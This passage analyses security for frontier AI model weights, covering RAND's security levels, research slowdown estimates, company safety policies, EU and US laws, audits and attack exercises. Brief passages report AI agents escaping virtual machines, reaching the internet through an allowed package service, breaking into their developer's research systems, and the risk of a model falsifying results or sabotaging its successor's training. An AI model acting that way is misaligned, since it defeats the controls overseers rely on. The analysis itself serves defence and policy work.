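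Some security controls, such as an air gap, a limit on outbound traffic and a ban on unsigned code, work the same way whether the attacker is a spy or a model. These controls would have blocked the route that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, when a package service connected their tests to the internet.

But the part left for later is central to the draft's main use case, which is companies whose models do most of the AI research. Such a model is already inside the air gap. It may write and run experiments that no person has fully reviewed, in confined environments outside the weight enclaves. Vetting doesn't apply to it, and an outbound limit can't stop it from falsifying results or putting a subtle flaw in its successor's training code. OpenAI's attack exercises have also shown that AI agents can break out of virtual machines, which are one kind of confinement the draft allows for these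 experiments.

### How much it would slow research

Critics of the highest security levels argue that security strong enough to stop a state would greatly slow research, including safety research. Defenders reply that a company can isolate only the model weights and leave most work unchanged. When RAND interviewed experts in 2024, they largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided over SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If either extreme were right, SL5 would add little protection for its extra cost.

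Experts disagreed most about the measures expected to do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. They disagreed just as sharply about outbound limits, which some considered extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, and others considered ineffective and severely disruptive. RAND reports these disagreements but doesn't estimate the productivity loss as a percentage.

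RAND's estimate that an SL3 security team requires 5 percent of staff is based on experts' judgment. The 3 percent slowdown for well-tuned confidential computing comes from tests on eight GPUs by people who work in the confidential computing business. Neither figure includes the time that researchers lose to reviews, escorts and isolation, which is the main point of disagreement between the two sides.

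A simple formula shows what the answer depends on. Let *w* be the share of research work that needs direct access to the weights, *k* how many times longer that work takes under SL5, and *r* how many times longer everything else takes. The same research then takes this many times as long as before:

(1 − *w*)*r* + *wk*

In the invented example, the experiment took about four days instead of one, so *k* is 4. If a tenth of all work needs the weights and the rest is unaffected (*r* = 1), research takes 1.3 times as long. If half of it needs the weights, research takes 2.5 times as long. If isolation also makes all other work take 20 percent longer (*r* = 1.2), these figures rise to 1.48 and 2.6.

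Defenders of isolation therefore need both *w* and *r* to be low. RAND supports a low *w*, because well-designed interfaces would let many researchers use a model without reading its weights. But *w* is probably higher for safety research than for many other kinds. Interpretability researchers study the weights and internal activity directly, and often don't know in advance what they'll want to look at. Reviewing each new program would slow them more than it would slow colleagues who run the same kind of training job every week. Outside safety researchers would also have less access, since RAND's SL4 benchmark bars third parties from the weights altogether.

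The draft gives less support to the claim that *r* would stay near 1. It calls for the strictest isolation for the weights, but it also calls for an air gap around the surrounding research network, partly to protect research ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that ideas are worth stealing because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. They also point out that a company can choose different levels for its weights and its ideas, such as SL4 for weights and level 2 for ideas. Level 2 would require little more than good industry practice. That mix comes closest to isolating only the weights, but capable spies would probably learn how the company builds its models.

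Security may also slow research less as AI systems take over more of the work. Agents that run experiments inside the network don't have to pass through mantraps or wait for escorts. Code reviews and limits on outbound data would still slow them down. Having other AI systems do the reviews could reduce the delay, but the company would then have to trust those systems.

### What has to start early and what needs government help

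A company can issue hardware keys within weeks, but building a shielded data centre, vetting hundreds of employees or changing a chip's design takes longer. The task force therefore wants companies to prepare the slow parts now, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They would pay for the buildings and hardware in advance, but their researchers could work under lighter rules until a model is dangerous enough to justify stricter ones.

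Waiting also makes security more expensive. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US think tank IAPS, argues that adding it to a finished data centre is more complicated and expensive than designing it in, and that some features have to be there from the start. AI companies are building data centres rapidly, so they are already deciding how secure their sites can be in 2029. RAND generally advises companies to complete one level before investing in the next, but makes an exception for measures that take a long time to put in place when a company may need to move up several levels within a few years.

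Starting early is harder to justify for measures that may prove unnecessary. If the task force later accepts less shielding, a company that has already paid for the full 100 decibels will have wasted money. Companies can reduce this risk by starting with things that are cheap to reserve but hard to add later, such as space between buildings, separate power supplies and a place in a chip maker's design process.

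Private companies can't do some of the work alone. A government can check job applicants against intelligence files, warn companies about planned attacks and give them access to vetted chip factories. The US National Security Agency certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than the draft requires, but only government bodies and their contractors can use them. RAND's SL5 benchmark also calls for counterintelligence support and physical protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material.

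Funding is another reason for government involvement. Like Brundage, IAPS expects private companies to spend too little on security, because others would bear much of the harm from a theft. A government could pay part of the cost or require the spending by law. Either step would give the government more influence over the companies, which is a drawback for anyone worried about governments controlling the most powerful models.

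### What experts would do first

Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists which work on AI security mattered most. These ten areas received the highest scores for importance:

| Rank | Priority |
|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents |
| 3 | Detailed permissions for what AI agents may do |
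| 4 | Confidential computing |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships on AI security |
| 7 | Methods for auditing AI companies and systems |
| 8 | A tamper-proof module for weights |
| 9 | Mathematical proof that systems prevent certain dangerous actions |
| 10 | Risk management for AI agents |

An open library of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness, followed by specifications for high-quality attack exercises, plans for responding to incidents, risk management for AI agents, models of how an AI system might attack its own infrastructure, and information sharing. Only information sharing and risk management for agents are also in the top ten for importance. Most of the cost-effective measures are documents and agreements that a few organizations could produce soon, while several of the most important ones need new hardware, new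 science or a national government.

Some of the researchers could profit from the results. Three work for Irregular, whose main services are attack exercises and audits for AI companies, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and workshop behind the ranking. Both services did well in it, with specifications for attack exercises second for cost-effectiveness and audits seventh for importance. Another researcher, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents and could benefit from the priorities on agents.

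The paper discloses these interests, and RAND had independent reviewers look for signs that they had influenced the method or the recommendations. The experts' scores, not the researchers' own views, determined the order. Because so few people were consulted, a difference of one or two places may mean little. The conflicts matter least for the top priority, national deterrence, because neither company sells it.

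## What companies promise, what laws require and how it is checked

No law requires AI developers to reach a particular level on RAND's scale. Each company decides how well to guard a dangerous model and sets this out in a safety policy, which it can rewrite at any time. Laws in the European Union and the United States now make parts of these policies mandatory, but they mostly let the company choose its level.

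### Five companies' commitments

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. Most of the policies describe abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need new safeguards.

The table covers five companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from April. OpenAI's entry comes from its *Preparedness Framework*. Meta's entry comes from its *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's from its *Risk Management Framework*, both published in 2025. ASL-3, in the first row, is the third of Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels", which are sets of protections.

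| Company | Ability that triggers stronger security | Attackers to stop | Exceptions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons (ASL-3) | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state attacks | Sophisticated insiders; states that target Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
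| Google | Severe help with weapons, hacking or manipulation (SL2+); speeding up AI research (SL3); automating it (SL4) | For SL2+, insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | Security already matches that of similar models, or the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks | An internal "governance function" |
| OpenAI | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Not specified | A rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
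| Meta | "High" or "Critical" risk in hacking or in chemical and biological weapons | Not specified | At "Critical", only what is technically feasible and commercially practicable | Leadership, after an internal review |
| xAI | None; the promise covers all critical model information | A motivated non-state actor | None stated for security | Staff named as "risk owners" |

None of the five companies promises to stop a leading state that makes a model its top target. Google comes closest, with SL4 for a model that could do the work of any of its AI research teams at about the same cost, but even SL4 isn't designed to stop the most capable states. Google also calls its levels recommendations for the whole field and considers them of limited use unless every developer adopts them.

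Google's SL2+ starts from RAND's SL2 and may add a team that looks for insider threats, attack exercises that imitate state-linked hackers, and a review of training data for signs of tampering. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, says the April version raised the standard for misuse risks to this level. It also found the new section on governance thin. Google follows RAND's goals but not its lists of measures, so outsiders can't use those lists to check Google's claim.

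Google's choice of SL2+ for models that are very good at hacking is hard to defend. The company acknowledges that well-resourced states might want such a model, but it expects automated defence to limit the harm from a theft and thinks stronger security would hinder innovation too much. Automated defence takes time to deploy, though, so it would do less to limit the harm from an early theft.

### Promises that companies weakened or left unfinished

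Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from its advice to the industry. The advice calls for security roughly in line with SL4 once a model can replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. Anthropic says it can't commit to following this advice unilaterally.

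Its reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development. This is a better argument against pausing than against spending on security, because a company can protect its weights better and still train new models. But SL4 would slow a company's research, so the argument partly applies to security too.

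For models that automate AI research, Anthropic promises ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats from insiders, both human and AI. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that its models are safe, or if all its competitors have adopted stronger protections than its own.

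GovAI, an AI governance research organization, argues in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about such constraints than to maintain a promise it wouldn't follow in practice. GovAI also fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

In an earlier change, made in October 2024, Anthropic dropped a promise to protect its less dangerous models against distillation because it judged that they had not reached the thresholds for harm. Sixteen months later, it reported the first large distillation campaigns against Claude.

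OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, whatever the release plans. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the April 2025 version didn't specify those safeguards. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model at that threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

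OpenAI was still working out its strictest rules when it already had a model that required them. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a new framework was coming. OpenAI made practical changes first. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that it reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that staff hold permanently instead of requesting them for a task. OpenAI applied the strictest controls to Astra and other cyber work, and many jobs remained paused until it could move them to secure environments.

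Under its exception for rivals, OpenAI may relax a safeguard only if doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions should prevent a race to the bottom, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company said it had more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorization for access to the weights and an early version of a limit on outbound data.

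Anthropic's record of changes to the policy (2026) includes a more detailed plan from October 2024, which the company describes as non-binding. To reach the weights, an employee would need a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval. The access would be temporary and as narrow as possible. Researchers would otherwise use tools that don't expose the weights, on computers that run only approved software. Anthropic also planned to create fake weight files that no employee has a reason to open, so that any attempt to open one would reveal an intruder. Security staff would search the company's offices for hidden listening devices.

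Several of these measures resemble those in RAND's SL3, but the standard covers fewer kinds of attacker: hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that attack many targets with known techniques. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, and the few non-state groups with comparable resources.

On May 14, 2025, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the standard further. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded every insider under a state's control and every "sophisticated insider", defined as someone who has or can request access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that this definition could cover many of Anthropic's technical staff.

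Anthropic gave separate reasons for the two dangers that ASL-3 addressed. For weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. For automated AI research, it was worried that a model might sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

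The first reason is weak, because a single employee can give a model to everyone by posting the file online. Meta's first LLaMA model spread quickly after it leaked. Having few possible thieves makes a theft less likely, but it doesn't limit how many people could use the model afterward.

The timing of the change looks bad but doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed the old standard. Two-person authorization and the outbound limit also hinder insiders, whether or not the standard counts them. But after the change, Anthropic could meet its own standard without showing that these controls would stop a well-placed employee.

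### How secure the companies actually are

Outsiders have published only rough estimates of AI companies' security. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that Google DeepMind's own framework put its security at level 0 out of 4, where level 0 meant ordinary industry practice. Google's scale is different from RAND's. In April 2025 the scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, forecast that the leading American developer would be at about SL2 in early 2026. The developer in the scenario is fictional, and the forecast was based on the judgement of a team that included another former OpenAI employee. If Thiergart's 2025 remark about weights on laptops is correct, some companies are below SL2.

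Anthropic's description of ASL-3 suggests a higher level of security. Most of the attackers ASL-3 covers are in RAND's OC3 tier, but so are many of the insiders it leaves out. If Anthropic fully meets ASL-3, its security is therefore between SL2 and SL3.

These estimates differ partly because they come from different years and measure different things. By RAND's standard, a company is only as secure as its weakest route to the weights. An estimate based on the best-protected servers might be SL3, even if a forgotten copy on a laptop would lower the company's rating to SL1. The people with the best evidence work for the companies or have signed agreements not to discuss it, so outsiders depend on former employees, policies and accidents for evidence.

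The public evidence fits RAND's SL2 with some SL3 measures better than it fits full SL3. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own research systems, and outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. Neither incident was a theft of weights, so they don't directly test the controls that matter most for RAND's levels. But SL3 is supposed to withstand an insider or a skilled criminal group, and OpenAI's agents started with no more access than a job running in a sandbox.

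### Laws that bind developers

Three laws deal with the security of frontier models.

| Law | Main security duty | Who and what it covers | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
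| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations with annual revenue over $500 million | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | As in California | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

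The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how a company can meet the European duty. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it obeys the law. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a company sets a security goal and names the attackers it intends to stop, who must include outside non-state groups and insiders. A draft from March 2025 would have required at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent, but the final version lets the company choose the level. The code then lists measures against theft, such as encrypting the weights, restricting access to them, screening staff and testing the defences. A company may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same aim. The security duties don't apply to a model less capable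 than one that anyone can download.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both the European code and California's law. The framework lists security measures under headings similar to the code's. OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for compliance in Europe and promises a repair plan if it finds it has broken its European commitments.

The European requirement to cover insiders is wider than Anthropic's ASL-3. Anthropic uses separate documents to handle legal duties that go beyond its policy, so this difference doesn't necessarily put it in breach. But someone who reads only the *Responsible Scaling Policy* could misjudge what Anthropic has to do.

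California's law requires a large developer to publish its framework, follow it and avoid making false statements about it, but doesn't set a minimum level of security. A company that promises SL4 and reaches only SL3 may therefore be breaking the law, even though it is more secure than a company that complies by promising and reaching SL2. This gives lawyers a reason to keep promises vague. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, so regulators can learn about problems that a company leaves out of its framework.

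The European code and California law treat the theft of a model's weights differently. Suppose a government copies the weights and nobody gets hurt, at least at first. Under the European code, the developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but stolen weights count as one only if the theft leads to death or injury. The developer might therefore have nothing to report in California until someone used the stolen model to do harm. Reports under both go to officials, so the public may not hear about the theft in either case.

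The penalties also differ greatly. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million in Europe and $1 million for a single violation in California. The California penalty would be a small fraction of the cost of the security team that RAND recommends for SL3.

All three laws identify the most dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, but this measure becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given ability about every eight months, then after about 27 months a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁵. California's threshold would not cover the new model.

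### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

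None of these deadlines is specifically about protecting weights or training data. The minimum standards could cover both, since "internal controls" might include limits on who can copy a model or change its training code. If the standards cover only safety tests and release decisions, the auditors could approve a company whose weights are easy to steal. The auditors will start work a month before the standards are due.

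### What an audit can show

A company can't publish a full description of its defences without helping attackers. Outsiders therefore need evidence that shows whether the defences work without revealing how to get around them.

The most common evidence of a company's security is a certificate. OpenAI is certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security risks systematically. It also undergoes regular SOC 2 Type II audits, in which accountants test whether its controls worked over a period of months. Outsiders can learn which systems the auditor examined, when, and with what result, but the details stay confidential. Both the standard and the audits are designed for businesses of all kinds, and neither tests whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a terabyte of model weights.

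An audit can also confirm that a control works as designed but miss a way around it. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its framework, which lists sandboxes with "restricted egress by default" (egress is outbound traffic). Two days earlier, OpenAI's agents had reached the internet through the package service that their sandboxes were allowed to use. An auditor who checked only the sandbox settings would have found nothing wrong.

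Anthropic is experimenting with a broader kind of review. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, with sensitive passages removed, and aims to have outside experts read a nearly complete version and comment on it publicly. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company and need approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. They may publish their disagreements and say whether the removed passages affect their conclusions, but they can't reveal what those passages contain.

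Such a review is required only when a report covers a model that has passed the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out enough to prevent outsiders from judging the risk. The Trust can also ask for one at any time. About once a year, Anthropic also pays for a separate review of whether it followed the policy's procedures. That review doesn't cover whether the procedures made its models safe.

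### Attack exercises

In an attack exercise, hired experts try to break into a company's systems. They could try to steal a dummy file as large as the real weights, so that success does no harm. The company could then publish the team's size, budget and starting access, how far the team got, and how long staff took to notice. It could keep secret how the team got in until it has fixed the flaws.

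A successful test attack proves that the defences have a weakness, but a failed one is only weak evidence that they are secure. If five independent exercises all fail, the attackers' real chance of success could still be 45 percent, because at that rate all five would fail about 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵). After 20 failures, the chance could still be 14 percent by the same calculation. No company can hire a team with a state's resources 20 times, so exercises alone can't establish SL5. The results also apply only to attackers with similar skills, and a company can make its defences look stronger by barring testers from using bribery or attacking through suppliers.

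### Incident reports and attestation

Incident reports show how defences performed against real intruders. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed six more cases and was introducing a process for reporting safety problems inside the company. A useful report states how long the intruder went undetected, what data they reached and which control failed. The company can usually publish these facts safely once it has fixed the flaw.

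A company that reports many security incidents isn't necessarily less secure than one that reports none, because it may be looking harder for them. If only the companies that report incidents get bad publicity, others learn not to report theirs. A legal duty to report helps counter this, but it doesn't reveal thefts that companies never notice.

Attestation lets an outsider check almost directly which code a server is running. An auditor can inspect a company's confidential serving code and publish only its hash. Customers or regulators can then request a server's attestation and compare the hashes to check that it is running the inspected code, without learning what the code does. The check does not cover other copies of the weights, so a company could pass it on every public server and still have an unprotected checkpoint in its research cluster. Someone with physical access to a server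 may also be able to forge its attestation.

### Competition and the incentive to spend

An invented example shows why Brundage and IAPS expect companies to spend too little on security. Suppose a $50 million project would cut the yearly chance of a theft from 10 to 5 percent, and a theft would cost the company $500 million and everyone else $5 billion. The project would save the company an average of $25 million a year and society as a whole, including the company, $275 million. Society would recover the project's cost within the first year, but the company would need two years to break even.

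Competition makes this worse, because a rival that skips the project can spend the money on computing power. Customers can't easily reward the more careful company, since they can't see the difference. The policies of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all reflect this pressure by tying some safeguards to what competitors do. Google argues that extra security does little good if another company guards an equally capable model less well, because a thief can steal that one instead.

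That argument is weaker when there are few leading companies. If two companies have equally capable models and each faces a 30 percent risk of theft, the chance that a thief gets at least one model is 51 percent. If one company cuts its own risk to 5 percent, the combined risk falls to about 34 percent. With five such companies, the same improvement lowers the combined risk only from 83 to 77 percent. The benefit would be smaller than these figures show if attackers switched to the less secure companies. Google's argument doesn't apply to a company whose model is clearly the best, because a thief can't get an equivalent anywhere else.

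A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of spending on security, though a national rule wouldn't bind foreign developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, the services that host models, and the businesses that use them to secure their systems. OpenAI can afford to comply more easily than a small competitor can, which is a reason to examine the details of its proposal, but not to reject the idea.

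Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. To assess security, such a body would need staff who can judge defences against attacks by a state, and most people with that experience work for intelligence agencies or the developers themselves. The body would also hold details of several developers' weaknesses, so it would need to be at least as hard to break into as the developers it inspects.
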